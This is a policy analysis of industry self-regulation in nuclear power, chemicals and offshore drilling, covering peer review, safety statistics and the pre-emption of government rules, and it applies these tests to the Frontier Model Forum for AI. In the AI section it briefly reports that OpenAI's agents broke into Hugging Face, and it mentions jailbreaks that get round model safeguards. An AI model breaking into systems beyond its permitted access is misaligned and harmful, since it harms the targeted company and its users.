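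Researchers could narrow this range if INPO gave them its old plant ratings. They could compare plants that narrowly received a poor rating with plants that narrowly avoided one, and check which had fewer precursors in the following years. Showing that badly rated plants improved would not be enough, because a plant that has had an unusually bad year will often do better the next year even if nobody intervenes.

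### Peer review in other countries

The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989, is roughly comparable to INPO. It reviews plants in much the same way but has less power over its members. Its members work in many countries under different regulators and, unlike American owners, do not all depend on one insurer that reads their evaluations.

Tokyo Electric was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear companies had also set up their own peer-review body in 2005. In 2012 they replaced it with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, modelled on the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The world association responded to the accident by reviewing plants more often.

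Fukushima is clear evidence that belonging to a peer-review scheme does not make a plant safe. Comparing it with American plants does not show that stronger pressure on Tokyo Electric would have prevented the accident. The plant's defences were too low for the tsunami, and visiting experts who concentrate on how people run a plant could easily miss a design mistake like that, however much power they have over its owner. INPO's evaluators have the same focus, and no American reactor has faced a similar wave.

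The Japanese institute's results are hard to judge because most of the country's reactors stayed shut for years after the accident. With so few reactors running, a fall in scrams is little evidence that safety improved.

### What the National Academies found offshore

In its 2023 study of the Gulf of Mexico, a National Academies committee tried to measure whether the risk of a disaster had fallen since 2010. It concluded that the data were not good enough and used expert judgement instead. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) lists the committee's ratings of the industry on 15 aspects of risk, in five groups, where 1 is negative, 2 concerning, 3 neutral and 4 good.

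| Area | Industry rating | What had improved | What was still weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety culture** | 2 to 3 | Some companies were actively working on it | Many were doing little or nothing |
| **Training and workers' powers** | 2 to 3 | Well-control training; workers' authority to stop a job | No rating above neutral for the industry as a whole |
| **How people work with equipment and procedures** | 2 to 3 | Better use of SEMS | Individual companies ranged from 1 to 4 |
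| **Equipment and design** | 2 to 3 | Significant progress over the decade | Little guidance on safeguards that depend on people |
| **Regulation** | Mostly 3 | New rules on well control; inspections aimed at the biggest risks | Little progress in testing workers' competence |

Overall, the National Academies committee judged that most of the industry had improved considerably and was "approaching a middle stage of maturity". The committee could not combine its 15 ratings into a single measure of risk, and other experts might have scored them differently. Still, it had little to gain from flattering the industry, and it identified specific problems.

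The committee credited the improvement to many changes, including compulsory SEMS, a separate safety regulator, COS itself, more than 250 new or updated API standards and two industry organisations that could cap a deepwater well. The government has since merged the safety regulator back into a larger agency. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives safety as one reason for the merger, but Democrats and environmentalists object that it reverses key reforms (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

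Progress was uneven. BSEE's review of the third round of SEMS audits found an average of five deficiencies per deepwater operator and 11 per operator in water less than 650 feet deep, and large differences in how effectively companies ran their systems. Contractors do at least 80 per cent of the work offshore, but BSEE can require only operators to have a SEMS. The committee was still worried about the division of responsibility between operators and contractors, which had failed on the Deepwater Horizon.

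The National Academies found little visible evidence, apart from the creation of COS, that companies were working together to improve safety culture. Unlike INPO, COS did not bring chief executives together to press one another. The committee thought fear of lawsuits discouraged oil companies from sharing information as openly as airlines and nuclear operators do.

### COS's own figures

COS has collected safety data from its members since 2013. In its first annual report, it counted no deaths or losses of well control among them that year, and its director said the industry was "even safer than before", according to Oil and Gas Online's *Center For Offshore Safety Report Highlights Industry's Safety Performance* (2015). The government recorded seven losses of well control across the industry in 2013. COS's members may have been better at controlling their wells, or they may have been lucky,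 since there were so few incidents industry-wide.

Later COS reports are less favorable. COS's most serious category includes any incident with a death, five or more injuries, a major leak, a loss of well control, at least $1 million of damage or a large oil spill. Members reported four such incidents in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. The rate per hour worked almost halved from 2020 to 2021 but was still more than twice the 2019 rate.

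The category also mixes accidents that have little in common. A load that falls from a crane and kills a worker counts the same as a loss of well control. The committee thought that injuries to individual workers, rather than the risk of a disaster, accounted for most of the rise and fall.

COS has a more revealing measure, the proportion of critical maintenance, inspections and tests that companies complete as planned. In 2021 operators averaged 89 per cent and contractors 98 per cent. The worst operator completed 72 per cent, leaving more than a quarter of this work undone or late. That is a reason to worry about its safeguards even if nobody was hurt. COS doesn't name the operator in its published figures, so outsiders can't check whether it caught up.

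Many companies have not joined COS, so it should be possible to compare members with non-members. A rough comparison using the 12 occupational deaths between 2020 and 2024 shows how little can be learned from deaths alone. Members did roughly three-quarters of the work and had four to six of the deaths, depending on how one assigns two deaths that COS left out and whose operators are unclear. By this count, the death rate among non-members was three to six times the rate among members.

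Four of the deaths outside COS happened in a single helicopter crash. Without that crash, the estimate ranges from no difference to a rate three times as high. Self-selection could also explain any difference.

### The government's figures

BSEE's data cover nearly the whole industry, so companies joining or leaving COS do not affect them. The table combines BSEE's *Performance Data Table 2024* (2025), its corrected figures for recent years and its *Offshore Incident Statistics*. The injury rate is the number of injuries and illnesses that led to time off, lighter duties or a change of job, for every 200,000 hours worked. The table leaves out 2020 to 2022, when some operators also counted Covid cases.

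| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Injury rate | Losses of well control | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2011** | 125.0 | 0.43 | 5 | 106 |
| **2013** | 115.8 | 0.33 | 7 | 109 |
| **2017** | 68.2 | 0.32 | 0 | 71 |
| **2019** | 71.2 | 0.30 | 2 | 84 |
| **2023** | 72.4 | 0.32 | 5 | 152 |
| **2024** | 70.0 | 0.32 | 0 | 160 |
| **2025** | 69.5 | 0.22 | 0 | 182 |

The injury rate fell by about a quarter between 2011 and 2013, while companies were adopting compulsory safety systems and COS was getting started. It was no better in 2024 than in 2017, but fell sharply in 2025. The published rate for all recordable injuries, including minor ones, fell more steadily. But some operators counted the more serious injuries twice until BSEE clarified its form in 2018 and 2019, so the longer trend is hard to trust.

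Offshore deaths are too few to show a trend. Bud's Offshore Energy reports that 2023 was the first year without a work-related death in US federal waters since at least 1963, so COS members' record of no deaths that year was no better than that of non-members. BSEE's incident page shows no deaths in 2025 either. The counts are also uncertain, since BSEE gives one death for 2024 on its incident page and three in its performance table.

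Losses of well control are the closest thing in the table to a warning of another Macondo, although most are minor. There were none in 2017, 14 between 2021 and 2023, and none in 2024 or 2025, so this measure would have made COS look effective in 2017 and 2025 but not in 2023. The National Academies, whose data ended in 2021, called these numbers volatile and considered the overall trends in major hazards inconclusive.

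Recorded fires more than doubled between 2017 and 2024, while companies removed about a third of their platforms, so fires per platform more than tripled. According to BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2024), the fire rate reached a new high in 2023 even as the total injury rate fell.

BSEE has attributed much of the earlier increase to small, controlled fires during welding and in kitchens. In 2019 it made clear that operators had to report fires that left only soot, charring or a smell. The 2019 clarification could explain a jump around 2020, but it less convincingly explains why fires doubled again between 2020 and 2025. Reported gas releases also rose, from 73 to 121. Companies may have taken several years to get used to the guidance, or their ageing platforms may be leaking more. At the start of 2022 the average platform in the Gulf was almost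 37 years old.

### Why injury rates say little about blowouts

A low injury rate offshore is no evidence that a company's safeguards against blowouts work, because injuries and blowouts usually have different causes. Most offshore injuries happen when people slip, strain themselves or get hit by something they are lifting, and a company can prevent many of them with gloves, handrails and better crane work. A blowout happens when the cement and heavy drilling fluid fail to hold back the oil and gas, the crew misses the signs, and the blowout preventer does not seal the well.

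BP's mistake at Texas City recurred on the Deepwater Horizon, where several investigations found strong programmes for preventing ordinary injuries but too little attention to major accidents. Construction research cited by the National Academies has found that a company's total injury rate does not reliably predict even deaths.

The risks of injury and of a severe blowout also tend to be highest at different sites. Old platforms in shallow water have worn equipment and often belong to smaller companies, so their workers may face a higher risk of injury, but low pressure in the wells limits how bad a blowout can be. Deepwater wells usually have newer equipment and richer owners, but much higher pressures. From the start of 2010 to the start of 2022, the number of platforms in the Gulf fell from 3,557 to 1,684, while the number in water at least 500 feet deep was 73 at both dates.

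Removing old platforms therefore reduces injuries and small spills but does almost nothing about the wells that could cause another national disaster. Companies removed the platforms mainly because they no longer produced enough oil and gas, so an industry body could not fairly claim credit for the resulting fall in injuries.

Failures of individual safeguards are a better guide to safety. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers sorts them into four tiers. The top two cover leaks, the third covers safeguards that failed without causing a serious leak, and the fourth covers weaknesses in upkeep and management, such as overdue tests. Events in the lower tiers happen often enough to be worth counting and can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. In 2023 the National Academies wanted companies to report all four tiers to SafeOCS, the confidential government database.

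SafeOCS already has this kind of information on blowout preventers and related equipment. Operators reported 995 failures in 2019, 633 in 2020 and 389 in 2021. Between 2017 and 2021, crews found more than 85 per cent of the failures while the equipment was not in operation, mostly during maintenance and tests, and only one failure let fluid leak from a well.

The fall in reports could mean that the equipment had become more reliable, that companies were drilling less or that they had stopped reporting some failures. Companies started 9.5 per cent fewer wells in 2021 than in 2020, which is not enough to explain a 39 per cent fall in reports. Under-reporting is plausible, because the agency that runs SafeOCS estimated from other records that operators had not reported almost 35 per cent of safety valve failures on producing wells in 2019 and more than 41 per cent in 2020.

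### How much credit COS can claim

The case that COS improved safety is weaker than the case for INPO. The government made safety systems compulsory shortly before COS began, so any benefit from better management could come from the rule, from COS's help in following it or from both. COS's guides and its work with auditors have probably made some platforms safer. But no one has produced accounts from offshore managers, comparable to those in Rees's interviews, of what they changed because of COS.

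Deepwater operators, many of which belong to COS, have had fewer audit deficiencies than small shallow-water operators, which suggests, but does not prove, that COS improves safety. Deepwater operators also have the most money and the longest experience of managing safety, and COS's first members came from among them. They would probably have had better audits even if COS had never existed.

A better test may now be possible. When COS cut its fees in 2021, some smaller companies joined, apparently because of the lower fees rather than a new interest in safety. Researchers could compare changes in these companies' overdue maintenance, equipment failures and gas releases with changes at similar companies that stayed out. The government already holds much of the necessary data on individual operators but does not publish their full safety profiles.

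## Testing whether an industry programme displaced government rules

An industry programme can make plants safer and still leave the public worse off if the government would otherwise have made a rule that did more. This charge is hard to test because the government never made the rule, or made it late or in a weaker form. Splitting the charge into four claims and looking for evidence of each makes it easier to test.

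| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **A rule was likely** | A law ordering officials to write one, or a draft with support behind it | Public anger after an accident |
| **The industry offered its programme instead** | Letters or testimony asking officials to wait | A general dislike of regulation |
| **Officials held back as a result** | The officials' own explanation at the time | The absence of a rule |
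| **The public was less protected** | A comparison with the rule officials would probably have made and enforced | A comparison with an ideal rule |

The programme pre-empted a government rule if officials held back from issuing it because of the programme, even if the rule would have been useless. Whether the public was worse off without the rule is a separate question.

### How the public can gain when a rule never comes

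*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) shows that pre-emption can, in theory, benefit everyone. It models a polluting industry and a public that can campaign for a rule. The companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. People see these cuts and decide whether to campaign for more. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government sets a rule that reflects how hard each side lobbied. The companies then make and sell their products.

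To win a government rule on pollution, people have to find out what the pollution does to them, agree on what to ask for, and out-lobby the companies. The companies know this, so they can avoid a rule by cutting just enough pollution that a campaign is no longer worth the time and money.

Suppose a campaign would cost the public $30 million and win a rule worth $100 million, a net gain of $70 million. The companies act first and voluntarily cut pollution, a benefit worth $75 million to the public. A campaign could still raise the total benefit to $104 million, but it would cost $29 million and leave the public with the same net $75 million, so nobody starts one. The public is $5 million better off than if it had fought for the rule, although it gets less pollution control. The companies also gain if the voluntary cuts cost them $60 million and the rule and lobbying would have cost them $90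 million.

The outcome depends on how much a campaign costs. If it cost more than the $100 million it could win, the companies would face no threat and do nothing. As campaigning gets cheaper, they have to offer larger pollution cuts. If it gets very cheap, they may prefer to fight the rule, which may leave the public worse off than when campaigning was more expensive. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that governments can do harm by funding lobbying by consumer groups. They also favour letting companies agree on pollution cuts together, because each company acting alone would rather leave the cuts to its competitors.

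The public's gain depends on the companies being unable to reverse their pollution cuts once the threat has passed, and on people being able to see what the companies have done. It also depends on lobbying by one side not greatly changing how much the other side gets from lobbying a little more. In the model, all members of the public are identical, so those who save the cost of a campaign also breathe the pollution. In practice, a national campaign group may save the money while the people living near a plant breathe the pollution.

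Even when all this holds, the public is better off only compared with the government rule it could have won. In the model that rule is too weak, because members of the public far outnumber the companies and have a worse free-rider problem.

In its early years, Responsible Care met these conditions poorly. Its pollution code set no numerical requirements, and outsiders could not see how individual members were performing, so people could have given up campaigning because of the programme without getting much in return. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 article reporting that Union Carbide had already used its membership as a reason to refuse stricter environmental commitments.

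### Who should set the rules for nuclear training

The best-documented case of pre-emption in the three industries concerns the training of nuclear plant staff. The Kemeny Commission had blamed poor training for much of the risk at nuclear plants. In January 1983 a new law gave the NRC 12 months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training. The regulations or guidance had to establish "instructional requirements". Senator Lowell Weicker had proposed this section of the law, and Congress added it to a nuclear waste bill on the last day of its session.

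By then INPO was working on its own scheme. According to the NRC's history of the case, INPO's accrediting board first met in August 1983 and approved five training programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant. In February 1984, a month after Congress's deadline, the NRC's staff proposed a rule under which each utility would work out what its jobs required and train people accordingly, a method taken from the Defense Department. The NRC would judge how well the training worked.

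INPO and the utilities objected at once. Eugene Wilkinson, who was about to retire as INPO's president, asked the commissioners to wait for the industry's own proposals. He said a rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". An official of another industry group, NUMARC, said a rule would "destroy industry initiative", because utilities would settle for meeting the NRC's requirements when they might have aimed higher. The industry accepted that the law required the NRC to act, but argued that guidelines or a policy statement would be enough.

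In June 1984 two dissenting NRC commissioners wanted a policy statement, but the staff still thought the law required a rule and sent the commissioners revised versions in June and September. In another dispute that June, over how much experience operators on each shift should have, Commissioner Gilinsky accused the industry of pressing the NRC to accept a "feeble approach". He wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

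In December 1984 NUMARC promised that every plant that had loaded fuel before 1985 would have ten key training programmes ready for accreditation by the end of 1985. The following month Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a national academy to train nuclear plant staff, so the industry also had to worry about Congress.

In March 1985 the NRC adopted a policy statement and put the rule aside for at least two years, provided the industry kept its promise. The statement endorsed INPO's accreditation and listed five elements of good training: analysing each job, setting learning objectives, designing the training around them, testing the trainees, and revising the training based on how they later performed at work.

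In September 1985 INPO set up a National Academy for Nuclear Training, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. This was fast progress, but it averaged only about four programmes a site, and the commissioners were concerned about those not yet accredited. Zack Pate, INPO's new president, committed INPO to tight deadlines and said that it would publicly name utilities that missed them.

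Public Citizen, a campaign group, thought the NRC had disobeyed Congress. It asked for a binding rule in 1986, and the NRC refused. A court dismissed its first lawsuit in 1988, ruling that the suit was too late to challenge the policy statement and too early to challenge the refusal. In November that year the NRC reissued the statement with small changes and said that INPO's programme was effective, which gave Public Citizen another chance to sue.

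This time Public Citizen won. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Wald (1990) held for the appeals court that Congress had asked for requirements, and that a requirement has to be compulsory. The NRC replied that its statement worked like a requirement in practice, since it watched the utilities closely and could act against bad training. But its lawyer conceded that the NRC could not punish a utility just for ignoring the statement. The NRC would have had to show that the plant was unsafe under some other rule.

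The NRC and the industry also argued that a compulsory standard would make plants less safe, because utilities would treat it as the most they had to do. Wald answered that the court had no authority to weigh this argument against the means Congress had chosen, and told them to take it to Congress.

Four other judges disagreed with the decision but did not call for the full court to rehear the case. Judge Williams explained that the NRC could probably write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted. The NRC acted on this suggestion. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc. v. Public Citizen* said that the agency was looking for a way to disturb the industry's programme as little as possible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1990.

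The NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected the staff's first new draft in 1991, calling it "highly prescriptive" and fearing that it would disrupt successful training programmes. The next draft covered the same jobs as INPO's accreditation and used the same method. The NRC issued the final rule in April 1993, more than nine years after Congress's deadline, and said that an accredited programme run to the industry's criteria would comply. INPO's accreditation therefore continued unchanged, though INPO did let the NRC put the accreditation criteria in public reading rooms.

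### How the training case does on the four claims

The NRC would probably have adopted its staff's draft rule if the industry had not objected. Congress had ordered the agency to act, and the staff had already revised the draft twice. However, the law's mention of "guidance" gave the commissioners an argument for doing less, which four appeals judges found persuasive.

The industry clearly offered its programme as an alternative to government rules, because Wilkinson told the commissioners so. The evidence that the commissioners held back as a result is nearly as strong. In its policy statement, the NRC gave the industry's efforts as a reason for waiting, and the Justice Department later said that the NRC had deliberately chosen guidance because the industry had developed an acceptable programme. Some commissioners may have preferred guidance anyway, but the timing fits the official explanation,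 since the statement came three months after NUMARC's promise.

The industry's scheme therefore pre-empted government regulation by delaying it, and perhaps also by weakening it, since the commissioners wrote the final rule to fit the scheme. It is much harder to say whether the public was less protected.

For more than nine years after the deadline, utilities had no legal duty to train their staff by this method. This gap would have mattered most at a utility that did not care what INPO thought. But the first proposed rule would have let utilities decide what each job required, so the public mainly lost the power to enforce the method, rather than a stricter method. Meanwhile, INPO was accrediting programmes to meet a public promise. The NRC's staff sat in on accreditation visits, audited training at eight utilities, and reported in 1987 that the industry was making progress.

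The NRC reported this while defending its own decision, and neither it nor the court compared operators' performance under accreditation with how they would have performed under a rule. Researchers might still learn something by comparing mistakes at plants that INPO accredited early with those at plants it accredited late, although the better-run plants were probably accredited first.

The case is also a partial test of Wilkinson's warning that a rule would halt accreditation. The 1993 rule did not halt it, but by then the programme was well established and the commissioners had taken care to protect it. A more demanding rule in 1984, when INPO had accredited only a few programmes, might have done so.

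The nuclear industry's promise on training was easier to check than Responsible Care's codes because it included a number and a date. The NRC could also return to its draft rule if utilities fell short. A regulator that agrees to wait for an industry programme would benefit from similar terms, and from having the waiting period end automatically unless it decides otherwise. The NRC planned to wait two years, but might have waited indefinitely without Public Citizen's second lawsuit.

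### Chemical rules that came anyway

There is fairly good evidence that chemical companies wanted to pre-empt regulation. In *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care*, Givel (2007) interpreted the industry's internal documents as evidence that the programme was meant to improve public opinion and hold off stricter laws. Internal documents deserve some weight because executives have less reason to make themselves look good when writing to each other than when speaking to the public.

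An earlier study, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), reached a similar view of the motive but was more hopeful about the results. Drawing mainly on Australian experience, it described Responsible Care as partly an attempt to weaken demands for stricter regulation. But it also quoted a senior executive who said that the big companies had concluded they could not "advertise their way out of it". Explosions and large leaks are hard to hide, so a company that wants a better reputation may have to run its plants better. The two motives can also go together, since a company may improve its plants to persuade legislators that they need not act.

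The main federal rules came anyway:

| Year | Federal action | Stage of Responsible Care in the US |
|---|---|---|
| **1986** | Congress requires plants to disclose toxic releases and help plan for emergencies | Not yet adopted |
| **1990** | Congress amends the Clean Air Act and orders new rules to prevent chemical accidents | Binding on association members for about a year |
| **1992** | OSHA issues its standard for managing dangerous processes | Codes in use |
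| **1996** | The EPA requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have risk management programmes | Optional outside verification available |

The American Responsible Care programme can't have pre-empted the disclosure law, because Congress passed that law two or three years before the trade association acted. The programme could have stopped the accident rules but did not. By 2002 the law required most of what was in the original codes. If the companies hoped the programme would keep the government from regulating their plants, they were largely disappointed.

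Companies may still have used Responsible Care to make these rules weaker or later than they would have been, or to defeat other bills that are now forgotten. To prove it, a critic would have to pick a particular bill or draft rule and show that officials dropped or softened it because of the programme. That evidence would have to come from the records of legislators and regulators, since the industry's internal documents can show only what it hoped for.

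The disclosure law may even have encouraged companies to regulate themselves. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, anything that makes campaigning easier increases the threat of a government rule, and the Toxics Release Inventory gave campaigners free information about every large plant. Companies in the inventory lost stock market value on the day the EPA first published the figures, and those that lost the most later cut their emissions by more than their competitors did.

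Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. They found lower releases per dollar of industrial output in states where more people belonged to either of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members may prefer to live in cleaner states, but the researchers tried to allow for this and concluded that companies polluted less where they had more reason to expect regulation.

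The pattern fits their theory, but it is not evidence that the cuts stopped any rule. It also reveals little about Responsible Care, since the figures cover all plants in the inventory, including those whose owners had not joined. It does suggest that a government should not assume it must choose between regulating an industry and letting it regulate itself. Cunningham reached the same view in a different way, and recommended that governments back the industry's codes with the law and let outsiders check compliance.

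### How a voluntary offshore practice became law

The government left the offshore industry's safety management programme, API's recommended practice RP 75, voluntary for 17 years before turning it into a rule.

According to BSEE's *SEMS Fact Sheet*, the government had already proposed making safety systems compulsory before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. It issued the final rule on 15 October 2010, six months after the disaster, and gave operators until November 2011 to put a system in place and until November 2013 to submit their first audit. The disaster presumably made the rule much harder to oppose.

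BSEE's explanation amounts to a criticism of the voluntary approach. Many large operators already had a safety management system, but the government could not enforce it, and other operators did not have one. A compulsory system would also address human causes of accidents that the existing equipment rules did not cover.

The 17-year delay before the rule is the strongest evidence that an industry programme pre-empted government regulation offshore. API had argued against compulsory safety management and could point to RP 75 as an alternative. But a regulator may be slow for many reasons, such as a shortage of staff or opposition elsewhere in government. Showing that RP 75 caused the delay would require evidence that officials were ready to act sooner but decided that the voluntary practice made a rule unnecessary.

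The public was probably less protected during those years, at least on platforms whose operators ignored RP 75. This does not show that an earlier rule would have prevented the blowout. BP was a large company with extensive safety programmes, and an operator can have every required document and still misread a pressure test.

Adopting the industry's text made this rule broader, although an industry can weaken a rule by supplying its text, and the presidential commission complained that API had done so. The government first proposed to require only the parts of RP 75 it considered essential, but commenters urged it to adopt the whole document, and it agreed. All 13 elements became compulsory, including record-keeping and checks before starting up equipment.

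The Center for Offshore Safety (COS) could not have pre-empted the first Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule, because the American Petroleum Institute (API) board approved the centre five months after the government issued the rule. COS also did not prevent the second SEMS rule in 2013. If it displaced anything, it was the independent safety institute that the presidential commission wanted. API offered COS as its answer to the commission, but we lack evidence that the government was likely to insist on an independent institute and gave up the idea because COS existed.

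### The NRC's cut in inspections

A government can reduce its oversight without changing its rules, by inspecting companies less often. Members of Responsible Care had fewer planned OSHA inspections than other chemical companies, and the NRC has decided to spend much less time inspecting nuclear plants.

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes to its routine inspections. Together with changes made in 2025 and others planned for security, these reduce inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspections at a typical site with two reactors would fall from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. Each site will keep its two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from visiting specialists. The commissioners voted separately on 3 April to approve a plan to halve the resources for security inspections,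 according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

The NRC gave several reasons for the changes. Congress had asked it in 2024 to find ways to improve its inspections, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. The plants' safety record had improved considerably since 2000, and some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the changes "right-size our oversight program", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026).

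An inspection that finds little may still be useful. The NRC's staff wanted to abolish a team inspection of how well each utility finds and fixes its own faults. In ten years, the NRC's inspectors had made 972 findings under this part of the programme. Only 12 were above the lowest level of significance, and none of those came from the team inspection. Crowell objected that the team was there to judge whether the utility's whole system for correcting faults was healthy, so that small problems would not grow into serious ones (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, 2026).

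The commissioners kept the team inspection but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. The staff had proposed cutting engineering inspections from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners' order, set out in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), cuts them further, to 175 hours every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Two of the five commissioners had written that annual engineering inspections should continue. One of them, Marzano (2026), argued in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014* that these inspections are meant to find equipment that is close to failing, and that their value shows only when an accident begins and the equipment has to work.

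Crowell also thought the staff's history of inspection hours somewhat misleading because it compared only the first year, 2000, with the present. That comparison makes it look as if inspections hardly changed while safety improved, but the hours rose to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling. Some of the improvement therefore happened while the NRC was inspecting more. The new level will be about half the peak.

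Critics outside the NRC were harsher. *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN report by Nilsen written before the vote, said the plan would allow more self-policing. In the same report, Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, cited Fukushima, where regulators had effectively let the plant's owner inspect itself. An NRC employee told CNN that government inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to lead to a major accident. Stephen Burns, another former commissioner, did not object to a reduction in itself but wanted the NRC to check afterwards that it had done the right thing. Edwin Lyman said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* that the security changes would replace a critical programme with "a stage-managed event".

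The NRC is also shifting its attention to new reactors. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the agency planned a dedicated office for licensing advanced designs. Crowell reminded his colleagues that investigators of Three Mile Island had criticised the NRC for being so busy licensing new plants that it neglected the ones already running.

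### Whether INPO is replacing the NRC's inspectors

The evidence so far doesn't support the conclusion that INPO has pre-empted these inspections. The commissioners' order gives INPO none of the work that the NRC is dropping. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes INPO's efforts to improve safety as independent of the NRC's oversight. Crowell wrote that INPO's assessments should complement the NRC's inspections, not replace them, and Marzano also called INPO a complement.

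The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, sent the NRC recommendations for changes in October 2024 and in February and July 2025, and the NRC's staff considered them. But asking for fewer inspections is different from offering to have INPO do them. The staff cited the plants' record, the new law and the president's order as their reasons. INPO may have contributed indirectly if it helped to produce the plants' good record.

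The NRC will in practice depend more on the industry, whether or not anyone planned it. Marzano wrote that the changes together mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies", and therefore wanted the staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO on sharing information. The commissioners agreed, but the staff will start that review only after an assessment of the changes, which is due in December 2028. The NRC will therefore inspect less for more than two years before the staff review the agreement, which predates the reduction.

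The order lets the staff restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But the staff has to notice the decline first, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse. The NRC is also raising the threshold for recording minor faults. Utilities must still correct these faults, but the number of findings will probably fall even if the plants are no better run. A 2028 assessment of the changes should therefore rely more on scrams and accident precursors.

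## Applying the tests to AI industry forums

The AI industry's main joint safety body is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It studies the dangers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The Forum publishes advice and runs a private channel in which members warn each other of risks. It does not inspect or punish its members.

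### What the Forum does

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, the Forum is a non-profit funded by member fees. Members' representatives make up its board, and it does not lobby. To count as frontier, a model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be some way behind the leaders and still qualify. Thomas (2026) noted in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum.

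The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. They cover subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, when to bring in outside assessors and how to keep AI agents secure. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.)

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that the members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. They can tell each other about weaknesses in their models, including "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They can also share information about attempts to break into or manipulate models, and about worrying new abilities, such as skill at hacking. A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security.

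Information-sharing is the part of the Forum's work that most resembles INPO's. But INPO's staff analyse events for the whole industry, and its inspectors later check what each plant did about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had successfully shared information. In May the Forum added that this had led to concrete improvements, but it gave no numbers or examples, so outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one of them mostly receives information from the others.

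### Whether the companies have reason to watch each other

The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners pay for each other's accidents, but no law does the same for AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawyers then brought a class action against OpenAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but its competitors presumably owe nothing.

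Suppose Congress created a fund for AI accidents the same size as the nuclear one, about $15 billion, and charged the Forum's six members equally. Each could owe $2.5 billion for another member's mistake, so each would want to know how the other five tested their models. Thomas discusses a different way to create a shared interest, in which companies that join a government-certified safety body get protection from lawsuits. If the body loses its certificate because of one member's failure, all the members lose their protection.

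Ordinary liability may not deter companies enough. A company that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about the part it could never pay.

AI companies do share a reputation, and 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But the threat of a federal rule is weak. President Trump opposes federal legislation and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), has called warnings about AI "hoaxes". Offshore drillers faced a stronger threat, because the government had just stopped them all from drilling.

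Barnett and King used share prices to measure what one chemical company's accident cost the others. Their method would be hard to apply to AI companies, because Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares in September 2026, and AI is only part of what Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft sell.

Competition is the biggest difference from nuclear power. A utility that skimped on maintenance in the 1980s did not win customers from distant utilities, but an AI company that skips a month of testing can release its model first and take customers from competitors that finish theirs. If that month is worth $300 million in profit and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the penalty has to exceed $600 million to deter skipping. The temptation may also grow as more competitors behave well, since a company that cheats is then further ahead.

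Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this pressure. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI shortened its testing before release. Thomas takes both as signs that companies can't fix the problem on their own.

### Independence and standards

The Forum is better separated from lobbying than Responsible Care or COS, but its board has no outsiders. INPO at least gives outsiders a majority on its training accreditation panels.

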